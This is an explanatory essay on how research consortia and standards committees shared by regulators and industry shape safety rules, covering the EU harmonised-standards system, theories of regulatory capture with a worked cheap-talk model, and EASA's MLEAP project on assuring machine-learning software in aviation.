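# How research consortia with regulators and industry shape AI safety rules

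## How does joint research turn into a safety rule?

Regulators, companies and research institutes often prepare the safety rules for a new technology together. They do some of the work in research projects, many of them publicly funded, and some in committees that write technical standards. Rules for aircraft parts, telephones, toys and now AI systems have all been developed this way. Joint work draws on the people who tend to understand a technology best, but the danger is that they help shape rules they must then follow. Whether it makes the rules favour industry, helps regulators learn faster, or does both depends a good deal on who drafts each text, who pays for the drafting, and who can reject the result.

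An *assurance requirement* is a rule stating what evidence a developer must give that a system is acceptably safe. For example, a company that prints "SPF 50" on a sunscreen bottle must be able to support that number. A *means of compliance* is a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. For sunscreen, the usual method has for decades been to apply the product to volunteers and measure how much ultraviolet light it takes to redden their skin. According to Cosmetics Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, companies use this test to support their labels, and it is also used to check products already on sale.

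In 2006 the European Commission, the EU's executive, encouraged the search for a replacement test that would not burn anyone. Part of the industry's response was a *research consortium*, a group of organisations that carries out a research project together under a shared contract or grant. Two companies, DSM Nutritional Products and Sun Protection Facilitator, started the ALT-SPF consortium to compare new tests with the old one. Their call for members, *Join the Consortium for Alternative SPF Test Methods*, appeared in the trade magazine Cosmetics & Toiletries and was open to makers of sunscreens and UV filters and to developers of rival tests. The testing company Eurofins, itself a member, reports that the consortium examined five techniques, two of which became international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published both. ISO is a *standards body*, an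 organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical standards by consensus.

ISO published both methods in December 2024, but the validation data did not appear in a scientific journal until the following September, according to the TGA, Australia's regulator of medicines and sunscreens. Committee members had presumably already seen the data, but outsiders had to wait nine months to check them. European authorities later ran their own trial. CosmeticOBS (2026) reported that officials from 11 EU countries used European Commission funding to pick 74 products from shops and online for laboratory testing. The Commission declared the laboratory method reliable in *EU moves to more ethical sunscreen testing* (2026). Public bodies had asked for the new test and later tried it out, but companies and their laboratories did much of the work in between. The whole process took most of two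 decades.

### From a broad goal to a rule

The path usually has five steps, though the order can vary (for sunscreen, official encouragement came before the research). It begins with a law that sets a goal too broad for an engineer to measure, such as that a product must not endanger its users. In the EU, the Commission drafts the law at public expense, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can each amend or reject it.

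Researchers then look for something measurable. In December 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning, software that learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. The agency listed areas in which nobody yet had a practical way to show that such software was trustworthy, and it started a project, MLEAP, to find methods for them. According to EASA, the EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded the project. Airbus Protect, a subsidiary of the aircraft maker Airbus, managed the work with two partners: LNE, a French testing laboratory, and the software company Numalis. The consortium wrote the reports, and EASA was free to ignore them. The agency also asked for access to the test cases and the main development records so that it could check the basis for the conclusions.

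Next the regulator drafts and issues guidance, paid for from its own budget. By May 2023, a year before the consortium finished, EASA had used MLEAP's preliminary results in the second issue of its guidance paper. Guidance isn't binding, but companies that don't follow it take a risk, because the same agency will later judge their applications.

A committee then turns the methods into a standard. EASA and the consortium presented their interim results in June 2023 to a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. In such committees the experts write the text, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Because the members work by consensus, a determined minority can delay a text that most members would accept.

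The standard gains legal force only when a public authority cites it in an official list, names it in guidance or refers to it directly in a law. A direct reference in law can make a voluntary standard mandatory, according to a summary of a hearing at the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026). At this stage the authority often writes only the standard's title and reference number, and it can reject the text more easily than rewrite it.

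### The European system since 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community wrote a lot of technical detail into separate directives for different products. National ministers wanted to end this practice and set out an alternative in the *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (Council of the European Communities, 1985). A directive would contain only the "essential requirements" for safety or some other public interest, and standards organisations would write the technical specifications. These would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. This is called *presumption of conformity*. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that is written at the Commission's request to support an EU law and can give products this presumption.

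The ministers wanted the law's essential requirements to be precise enough to enforce, and precise enough for inspectors to certify a product even where no standard existed.

The European Commission described the current process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. At CEN and CENELEC, experts on a technical committee write the draft. Commission officials attend and advise, but they have no vote and the Commission cannot dictate the technical content. The draft goes out for public comment, and then the national standards organisations that make up the two bodies vote on it. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption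 of conformity begins only then. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

If a firm builds a machine to the cited standard, inspectors in every member state must start from the assumption that the machine is lawful. A firm may use its own design instead, but it has to prove that the machine meets the essential requirements, and under the 1985 model it needed an attestation from an independent body to do so. In either case, a member state can pull a dangerous machine off the market, and it can report that the standard itself was at fault. Most firms will still follow the standard if they can, so the people who write a voluntary standard have a good part of the influence that legislators have.

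The presumption can also cover less than a firm might assume. It extends only to the legal requirements that the standard addresses, according to a checklist for drafters on ETSI's portal. KAN, a German commission that follows standards on safety at work, warns users in *Presumption of conformity* that even a citation in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard deals with every necessary aspect.

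Most of the money for standards work is private. Employers lend their experts, and the standards bodies get part of their income from selling the finished documents. The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to attend. By the Commission's figures, the average yearly grants are €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for trade unions. Together they come to about €4.2 million a year for standards work in every field, which is little compared with the resources of large manufacturers' engineering departments.

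Two EU Court of Justice rulings have made the setting of harmonised standards less private. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court stressed the Commission's duty to closely monitor how these standards are made. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, which puts the income from selling them in doubt.

The other complaint is that European standards take too long. They take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to examine them. The Commission also wants wider use of *common specifications*, technical texts that it adopts itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Industry groups criticised the idea.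 Under a compromise of June 2026, the Commission may bypass the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months, according to Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The EU's AI Act relies on the same standards system, and its first harmonised standard appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed a month later.

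### Regulators that write their own technical rules

Some regulators write technical standards themselves. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, has its own mandatory standard for bicycle helmets. A helmet must keep the peak acceleration of a dummy head below 300 g, or 300 times the pull of gravity. *Development of the STAR Evaluation System for Assessing Bicycle Helmet Protective Performance* associates that limit with a more than 50% risk of skull fracture or severe brain injury. European makers generally follow EN 1078, a standard from CEN.

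Both standards limit only straight-line acceleration, although cyclists tend to hit the ground at an angle, which also twists the head. *A Review of Cyclist Head Injury* calls current standards outdated for this reason. As one remedy, a CEN working group proposed a test with three angled impacts, which researchers derived from reconstructions of 1,024 bicycle accidents. *A New Assessment of Bicycle Helmets* uses this test.

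EASA works somewhere between the two models. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes non-binding standards that the agency adopts itself and that national authorities must accept as proof of compliance. An airline or flight school may use another method, but it loses the presumption of compliance and needs approval first. The legal effect is close to that of a harmonised standard, except that the regulator issues the text, though it need not have written all of it. For example, the November 2026 drone update in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* names a EUROCAE specification for exchanging data about restricted flying zones.

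### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

News reports and company statements may describe quite different kinds of joint safety work as "collaboration with the regulator".

| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who usually pays | What comes out | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study under contract to a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or a public research budget | A report | The regulator |
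| Grant-funded consortium | The partners, within a topic the funder has chosen | The funder, sometimes with the partners' own money | Methods, data and reports | Any regulator or committee |
| Advisory committee | The regulator | The regulator, or the members' employers | Advice | The regulator |
| Standards committee | The members, or the Commission through a request | The members' employers, with some public grants | The text of a standard | The voting members, then the authority that would cite it |

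Some projects do not fit a single row. MLEAP had a consortium and Horizon Europe funding, like a grant project, but EASA had chosen the questions and the form of the answers, as a client would. Anyone judging whether industry steered such a project needs to find out who chose the questions, since that cannot be inferred from the fact that a consortium did the work.

The EU has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for advisory committees than for standards committees, although standards committees have more direct control over the wording of safety rules. Experts who advise the Commission on new laws must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but members of standards committees do not have to. Officials who receive an advisory committee's paper then write their own text, while a standards committee's paper may become the text that inspectors use.

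### Why regulators join

The European Commission defended the difference by telling the Ombudsman that applying the conflict rule to the AI standards committee would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs. The point about expertise is sound, even though the Commission was answering a complaint and had every reason to make the arrangement look unavoidable. Someone who has never built a given kind of system will find it hard to say which test would expose its faults.

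Companies also hold the data and the systems. MLEAP tested its methods on software that transcribes air traffic control radio, on collision avoidance for drones and on the visual inspection of aircraft during maintenance. A certification agency does not normally produce recordings, flight software or inspection images, so it must get them from those who do, and a joint project is a cheaper and friendlier way to do that than a legal order. Companies join because they want to know early what evidence the regulator will accept and to have a say in that decision.

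Regulators need fewer people to check a test than to invent one. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. Reviewers can catch a vague clause or a test that nobody could repeat. They are less likely to catch a hazard that no one on the committee chose to mention, which leads to the suspicion of *capture*, a lasting shift of regulation towards the regulated industry.

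## How can capture be told apart from learning?

Capture and learning look much the same from outside. In both, company engineers meet officials, the officials come away with new ideas, and the next version of the rule often suits the companies. *Regulatory learning* occurs when a regulator gains knowledge that makes its requirements more accurate or lets it write them sooner. For example, an agency might drop a test after engineers call it useless. The minutes of the meeting could be almost identical whether the engineers showed that the test measures nothing useful, in which case the agency has learned something, or merely found it expensive, in which case dropping it may be capture.

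### Buying the rules

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. He was disputing the view, held by many economists at the time, that regulation was an attempt to protect the public and that bad rules were mistakes. A government can force people to obey, which no company can, and Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. Barriers are often worth more than cash, because subsidies attract newcomers who then claim a share. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Everyone else tends to stay quiet, because each person loses too little to make the matter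 worth following.

Stigler's best-known evidence comes from limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every US state had in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted tight limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together these factors explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with road surfaces could exist without lobbying, because a state with weak roads has a good public reason to keep heavy trucks off them. Stigler also examined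 when states began to license barbers, vets and other occupations, but called those results "not robust".

Stigler's article became the standard reference on capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, marked the article's fiftieth anniversary with an essay on its weaknesses and virtues, the first weakness being that Stigler had overclaimed.

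Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, later defended a less absolute version of it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may do more good than harm to health or safety and still hurt competition. US drug approval is an example, since large, established companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. An assurance requirement might likewise benefit both the public and the biggest firms.

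### Overload and shared outlook

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of several other ways a company can influence a regulator, including coercive pressure, lobbying with information, and the "revolving door" through which officials leave for jobs in the industry. In one family of models, a legislature relies on a regulator to find out the facts about a firm, and the firm may reward the regulator for hiding them. Joint research raises a different worry, that the regulator never learns the facts.

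*Information capture* is capture that works by controlling what the regulator knows or by flooding it with material. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes the flooding. Anyone may send a US federal agency as much material as they like about a proposed rule, and the agency has to consider all of it, whereas US courts limit the length of appeal briefs. Companies can afford to send studies, technical appendices and follow-up letters, and to back them with threats of a lawsuit. Groups that speak for the public run short of money and experts, and they struggle to explain to donors why an obscure technical detail matters. Many of them drop out, so the agency hears mostly from companies.

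According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Her main example is pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, but a standards committee that circulates hundreds of pages of drafts could have the same problem. People whose employers pay them to read the drafts will keep reading, but a volunteer from a consumer group may stop.

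*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) is about officials who come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak suggests that they are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they regard as their own kind, who have higher status, or who belong to their social circle. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new US consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. An executive mistook an employee of the company's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

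Much of the evidence comes from experiments. Volunteers give more money to members of their own group even when researchers have formed the groups arbitrarily, and trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. These effects are probably real, but an experiment with small sums of money can't show how much they would influence a safety rule. A research consortium creates the conditions for these effects, since it can put officials and company engineers on the same project for years, but that time may also teach the officials to recognise weak arguments.

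Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. In the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who already believed in light regulation before meeting any bankers may make exactly the decisions bankers want.

### What would count as proof

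Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They ask anyone who makes the charge to do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that others could show the account to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

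Very little of the evidence usually offered for capture establishes it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter. Checking that prediction requires looking at what the commission did.

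Industry's presence on a committee proves even less. Companies may join to weaken a rule, to explain their technology, or to learn early what evidence they will need. Their presence therefore fits capture and learning equally well. A company's absence doesn't rule out capture either, because the company could have paid for the research the committee relied on.

A company's gain is also not enough to show capture. The developers of the two sunscreen tests that became ISO standards presumably profited, but volunteers also benefit if fewer of them need to have their skin reddened. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, observed that regulation always redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Reiss (2014) objects to the word "capture" itself because people who use it tend to presume that close ties between regulators and industry are bad before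 examining them.

Defining the public interest is often the hardest part of telling capture from learning. In 2003 the US regulator of national banks proposed rules that would let those banks ignore more state laws, and it received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept its central point. This looks like capture, and such policies later contributed to the financial crisis. But Kwak notes that defenders could plausibly argue at the time that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, so one has to judge it by what people could have known at the time.

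Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too strict in requiring intent, and they accept that this may cause them to miss some real cases. Even with US airline regulation, which they consider probably the closest to a full demonstration, they find proof of the industry's part elusive. The information capture that Wagner describes would often fail their test, because it can happen without anyone intending it. Intent matters a great deal when someone accuses a company of wrongdoing, but less when a regulator is deciding how to set up a committee. If a safety limit is too lax because only the companies could keep up with the paperwork, people will get hurt just as they would if lobbyists had weakened it on purpose. It therefore makes more sense for the regulator to ask whether the industry's actions caused the shift than whether anyone is to blame.

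Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the rule is worse than it should be but still better than none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. They call capture "corrosive" when it loosens rules or their enforcement, whereas Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. With safety requirements, corrosion is usually the bigger danger. Critics often go straight from evidence of influence to arguing for no rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), for example, cites Stigler as part of a broader case against new AI-specific laws. If most capture is weak, as Carpenter and Moss suspect, repairing the rule will usually be better than dropping it.

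### How much can an interested adviser credibly say?

Suppose a city has to set a speed limit for delivery robots on its pavements. The right limit is somewhere between 0 and 10 km/h, and the city considers every value in that range equally likely. The manufacturer knows the right limit from its own braking tests but wants one that is 1 km/h higher. It can tell the city anything, and the city can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much honest information can pass between two such parties.

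If the city believed any exact figure, the manufacturer would add 1 km/h to the truth. The city would expect this and subtract 1, so the manufacturer would add 2, and soon the city could learn nothing from exact figures. Vaguer statements can still be credible. The manufacturer can say "below 3" or "above 3", and the city then picks the middle of the range, either 1.5 or 6.5. If the right limit is 2, the manufacturer wants 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it does best by telling the truth. If the right limit is 5, it wants 6, which is closer to 6.5, so the truth is again its best choice. The boundary is at 3 because a manufacturer that knows the right limit is 3 wants 4, which is halfway between the two possible decisions.

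The general version puts the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm wants a rule that is laxer than the right one by *b*, which is 0.1 in the example, and the regulator's loss is the square of the gap between the rule and the truth. The number of different messages that the firm can credibly send is at most *N*, the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which passes, and three give 1.2, which does not. The two sides could also settle on fewer messages, but under some further assumptions both would prefer, before the firm learns the truth, to use as many as possible. The regulator's expected loss is then

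1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the regulator would lose if the messages divided the scale into equal bands. The second is the extra loss because the firm's bias makes the bands unequal. The table also includes a case in which the city has its own test, which reveals the truth half the time. The last column is the square root of the loss, converted back to km/h.

| What the city has to go on | Credible messages | Expected loss | Typical error |
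|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 0.083 | 2.9 km/h |
| Advice from a firm with *b* = 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 1.8 km/h |
| Advice from a firm with *b* = 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 1.3 km/h |
| Advice from a firm with *b* = 0.1, plus the city's test | 2 | 0.015 | 1.2 km/h |

Even biased advice is much better than none. The test halves the remaining loss, because the city makes no error when the test works and is no worse off than without it when it fails. The firm has no new reason to lie, since the city relies on its advice only when the test fails. (This assumes that the test works equally often whatever the right limit is, and that the firm can't interfere with it.) Adding the test helps about as much as halving the firm's bias would. Regulators can seldom change what a company wants, but they can pay for a laboratory to run the test. If *b* is 0.25 or more, however, nothing the firm says is credible,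 but the test still halves the loss.

The bands are also narrower at the strict end. With *b* = 0.05, the boundaries fall at about 1.3 and 4.7 km/h, so the strictest message places the true value within a band 1.3 km/h wide, and the laxest within one 5.3 km/h wide. A company's warning that a product needs a tight limit is therefore more informative than its assurance that a loose one will do.

If the city let the manufacturer choose the limit, the limit would always be 1 km/h too high. The same arithmetic gives a loss of 0.1², or 0.01, which is lower than any figure in the table. The rule would favour industry every time and still be more accurate than one set by an independent but poorly informed city, so capture and learning can occur together.

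That is a weak argument for letting companies write safety rules, though, because the city does better with advice and its own test once the manufacturer wants more than about 1.4 km/h extra. If the firm chooses the limit, any error will be on the high side. Squared loss also treats such an error as no worse than setting the limit too low by the same amount, but a robot that is too fast may break someone's leg, while one that is too slow only delivers dinner late.

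### What the model leaves out

In the model the two sides meet once, but real companies and regulators deal with each other for decades. A company that officials catch exaggerating will find it harder to persuade them next time, which should make advice more honest if the truth comes out. When accidents are rare, that may take years, and the engineers who gave the advice may have moved on by then. Cultural capture also depends on long relationships.

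When a consortium includes several firms, rivals can expose each other's exaggerations, and the ALT-SPF consortium had an advantage here because it admitted developers of competing sunscreen tests. But competitors may all want a laxer rule, in which case agreement among five companies shouldn't count as five independent opinions. Adding advisers can even make matters worse. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, models several advisers who each hold a different piece of the information. In the model, they convey nothing to a single listener but can convey everything if there are several listeners. The paper applies this result to the question of how open advisory committees should be. It suggests that a committee's audience can matter as much as its membership.

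The example's most serious omission is how the question gets chosen. Everyone in it knows that the city is choosing a speed limit, but in a joint project, companies may help decide which hazards to study. The manufacturer could answer every question about braking honestly and never mention that its robots fail to notice white canes. Even a perfect test of braking distance would not reveal this.

In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he learns only what serves his own interests. If he has to persuade someone else, who will discount self-serving findings, he may have reason to investigate matters useful to both. Under those conditions, the decision-maker does better to take advice than to hand over the decision. This is a better argument than the speed-limit arithmetic for letting companies do research while the regulator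 keeps the final say.

The manufacturer can also make claims without penalty and without being bound by them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models that assume this with models in which an informed party can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. If the city could demand original braking records that nobody could fake, it could treat any missing record as bad news. EASA moved in this direction when it asked the MLEAP consortium for its test cases and main development records. But a regulator without the staff to read such records may face the overload that Wagner describes. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel therefore wants AI regulators to build their own capacity to evaluate companies' claims.

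### Four questions to ask of any case

Few cases allow the full proof Carpenter and Moss ask for, but four simpler questions can still separate the more suspicious cases from the rest.

1. Did the rule change? The way to find out is to compare the final text with the previous rule, or with a draft from before the joint work began. A consortium whose report nobody used has probably neither captured nor taught the regulator much. If a rule stays the same although people know of a hazard, that also needs explaining, since companies may have blocked the change.

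2. In whose favour did it change? This requires some account of what the public needed, preferably one that somebody wrote down before the result was known. A new test that costs companies more and finds more faults is unlikely to be capture. One that costs less and finds fewer faults deserves suspicion. If it costs less and finds just as many, both sides have gained.

3. How fast did it change? Learning should bring good rules sooner, but speed alone can mislead. Wagner notes that overworked officials may be relieved when industry writes a rule for them, because they can finish it sooner. Delay can help or hurt companies. It helps them if an old, lax rule stays in force in the meantime, and hurts them if they can't sell a product until the new rule exists.

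4. Could the regulator check what it was told? It might have had the raw data, a test of its own or a well-informed source with different interests. European authorities did run their own trial of the new sunscreen tests, but only after ISO had published them. A regulator can ask this question before anyone has drafted the rule, when it still has time to arrange a test.

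## What did Europe's aviation regulator learn from joint projects on machine learning?

EASA began joint research on machine learning years before it proposed any rules, which gave it time to arrange tests. Its MLEAP project ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 on a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The European Commission delegated the project's contractual and technical management to EASA, as the agency noted in *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final report.

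MLEAP is probably the closest precedent for writing assurance requirements for advanced AI. For the project, a regulator, a subsidiary of an aircraft maker, a public laboratory and a small software firm spent two years studying what evidence a developer should give for software that nobody wrote line by line.

### Why the old method fails

Engineers writing conventional aviation software start from a requirement, such as warning the pilot when another aircraft comes too close. They break it into smaller requirements and write code for each one. An inspector can then trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves. Engineers draw this process as a V. The requirements become more detailed down the left side, the code is at the bottom, and the tests go up the right side, each checking the requirements directly across from it.

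A neural network doesn't allow this. It consists of numbers, often millions of them, that a training program has adjusted until the network's outputs match a set of examples. An engineer can't point to one of those numbers and name the requirement behind it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing the industry's standard, describes the same gap: people can't directly understand the design of such a model or trace its details back to what the system is for.

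Testing alone won't show that a machine-learning system is safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials in a row without a failure, all typical of real use. If the developer retrains the network after a failure, the count starts again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a very large range of inputs.

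Under EASA's *learning assurance* framework, inspectors examine how the developer chose the data, trained the network and tested it, because they can't trace the finished network. The framework came from a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss startup, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*.

Daedalean was developing machine-learning equipment for cockpits and needed a way to get it approved. The first study, in 2020, used the company's visual landing guidance as its example and produced a "W-shaped" version of the V-shaped development process. The second used a system that spots other aircraft, and worked out the later steps, in which developers install a trained network on real hardware. EASA drew on both studies for the draft guidance it published in April 2021, a month before the second one formally ended. These details come from the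 company's own announcement, AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), which also says that 113 of the second report's 136 pages are public.

A company that wanted approval helped to design the process for getting it, three years before MLEAP finished. This may have mattered more than anything MLEAP did, because all of EASA's later work on machine learning kept the W-shaped development process.

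### The W, step by step

One of MLEAP's test cases was a system that looks for damage in photographs of aircraft. A developer following the W would go through roughly these steps:

1. Write down what the system must do and the conditions it will work in, known as its *operational design domain*. Here that includes the types of damage, the lighting, and how blurred a photograph may be.
2. Collect and label photographs that cover those conditions, and set some aside for a final test.
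3. Choose a type of model, a training method and the measures of success.
4. Train the model, and use a separate batch of photographs to compare versions.
5. Test the chosen model on the photographs set aside in step 2. This completes the first V.
6. Convert the model so that it runs on the equipment inspectors will use, which can slightly alter its behaviour.
7. Test the converted model, have someone independent check the data and the training, and test the whole system against the original requirements.

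In these steps, EASA specifies what a developer has to show, but often not how. Under objective LM-04, for example, the developer must provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees". *Generalisation* is a model's ability to perform as well on new data as on its training data, so the developer must quantify how much worse the model could perform on new data. When EASA set this objective, it was unclear whether anyone could meet it for a real aviation system.

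### What MLEAP tested

The partners began with simple public datasets, including photographs of clothes and handwritten digits, and then moved on to aviation. One system had to find dents and lightning damage on aircraft with 95% accuracy. A second transcribed air traffic control radio and was supposed to get no more than 10% of the words wrong, whatever the noise or accent. A third told drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its neural networks replaced large tables of precalculated answers, so the testers could compare each output with a known correct one. They had no complete set of correct answers for dents or speech.

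LNE, the French public testing laboratory, presented the results on data quality. A dataset is *complete* if it covers all the conditions in which the system will work, and *representative* if those conditions appear in realistic proportions. The two aims can conflict, because a model may learn to handle a rare case only if the developer adds more examples than would occur in real life. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, but none of the tools they tried could isolate even a few of them. All the methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. The experiments on speech data produced nothing useful.

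EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into small cells and checking that the data fill them. If each condition is split into ten bands, three conditions produce 1,000 cells and ten produce 10 billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) still describes proving complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle.

Airbus Protect presented the work on generalisation. The partners calculated *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how far a model's performance can fall on new data. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks, which have many layers. Some measures that developers use to assess generalisation gave better scores to models that generalised worse. The partners also tried two ways of correcting unbalanced training data for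 the drone system, but neither clearly helped it generalise.

Galibert and colleagues also questioned what a target of 95% accuracy means. The 5% of errors matter more if they are concentrated in similar cases. A system could meet the target and still be dangerous if it missed every dent under a wing. If it missed one dent in twenty at random, that would be a nuisance, but a second photograph might catch the dent.

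Numalis presented the work on *robustness* and *stability*, which EASA treats separately. Robustness is whether a model keeps working when its input is noisy or unusual, while stability concerns ordinary inputs. The partners compared three kinds of method. Statistical tests run the model on many samples. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement. Formal methods prove mathematically that no input within a given range can produce a certain error.

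A proof is stronger evidence than any number of tested samples, but most proofs cover only small changes to one input, such as slightly altering a photograph's brightness. Proofs can cover a wider range of inputs in systems that take few of them. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers had already proved ten properties of early networks for the drone system. Galibert and colleagues rated formal methods suitable for checking a trained model's stability and recommended combining them with the other kinds of methods.

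Numalis sells software based on formal methods, so it stood to gain from that rating. The report does acknowledge that most of the tools are still academic and struggle with large models, but a regulator would still want a second opinion on this chapter from someone who doesn't sell such tools.

### From the project to the rules

| Date | Text | Who writes it | Link with joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
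| April 2021 | EASA's first guidance, in draft | EASA | Used findings from both Daedalean studies |
| March 2024 | EASA's second guidance | EASA | Used MLEAP's interim results |
| November 2025 | Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | EASA, with outside support | EASA took the second guidance as its basis |
| Due December 2026 | Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | A joint committee | EASA and MLEAP presented interim results to it |

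The influence of a particular finding is harder to trace than that of a document. In September 2026 EASA advised Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to ask developers whether their data were representative and how they had verified generalisation and robustness (EASA, 2026). These questions match MLEAP's three topics almost exactly. But EASA had chosen the topics before it hired the consortium, so the match doesn't show that the consortium changed anyone's mind.

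The project's 258-page interim report fed into EASA's second guidance. According to EASA, the report reviewed existing research, selected promising methods and offered a first version of a general development process. The partners tested the selected methods on the aviation systems afterwards, and their final report is dated 28 May 2024, more than two months after EASA published the guidance. EASA's staff could have passed on later results informally, but the documented contribution is a literature review and a process diagram, which is useful but less than one might expect from a project built around experiments.

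The final report could influence the rules instead, and EASA said the report would provide "crucial support" for them. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the agency is basing the rules on the second guidance and aims to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its first proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give 2027 as the end of this phase.

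The requirement for generalisation guarantees will be a good test of how joint projects influence EASA's rules. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, describes EASA's guidance as requiring quantifiable bounds, even though MLEAP, a project led by an Airbus company, couldn't obtain useful ones for deep networks. EASA may have kept the requirement despite this difficulty, or it may simply have published the guidance before the project's final report arrived. If the adopted rule drops the guarantee, EASA should explain what evidence will replace it.

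### The standard that companies may actually follow

EASA's rules will probably leave much of the detail to ED-324/ARP6983, a standard on developing aviation systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to prepare it, with members from companies, authorities and universities. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for such systems, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance. If they do, most companies would probably follow it.

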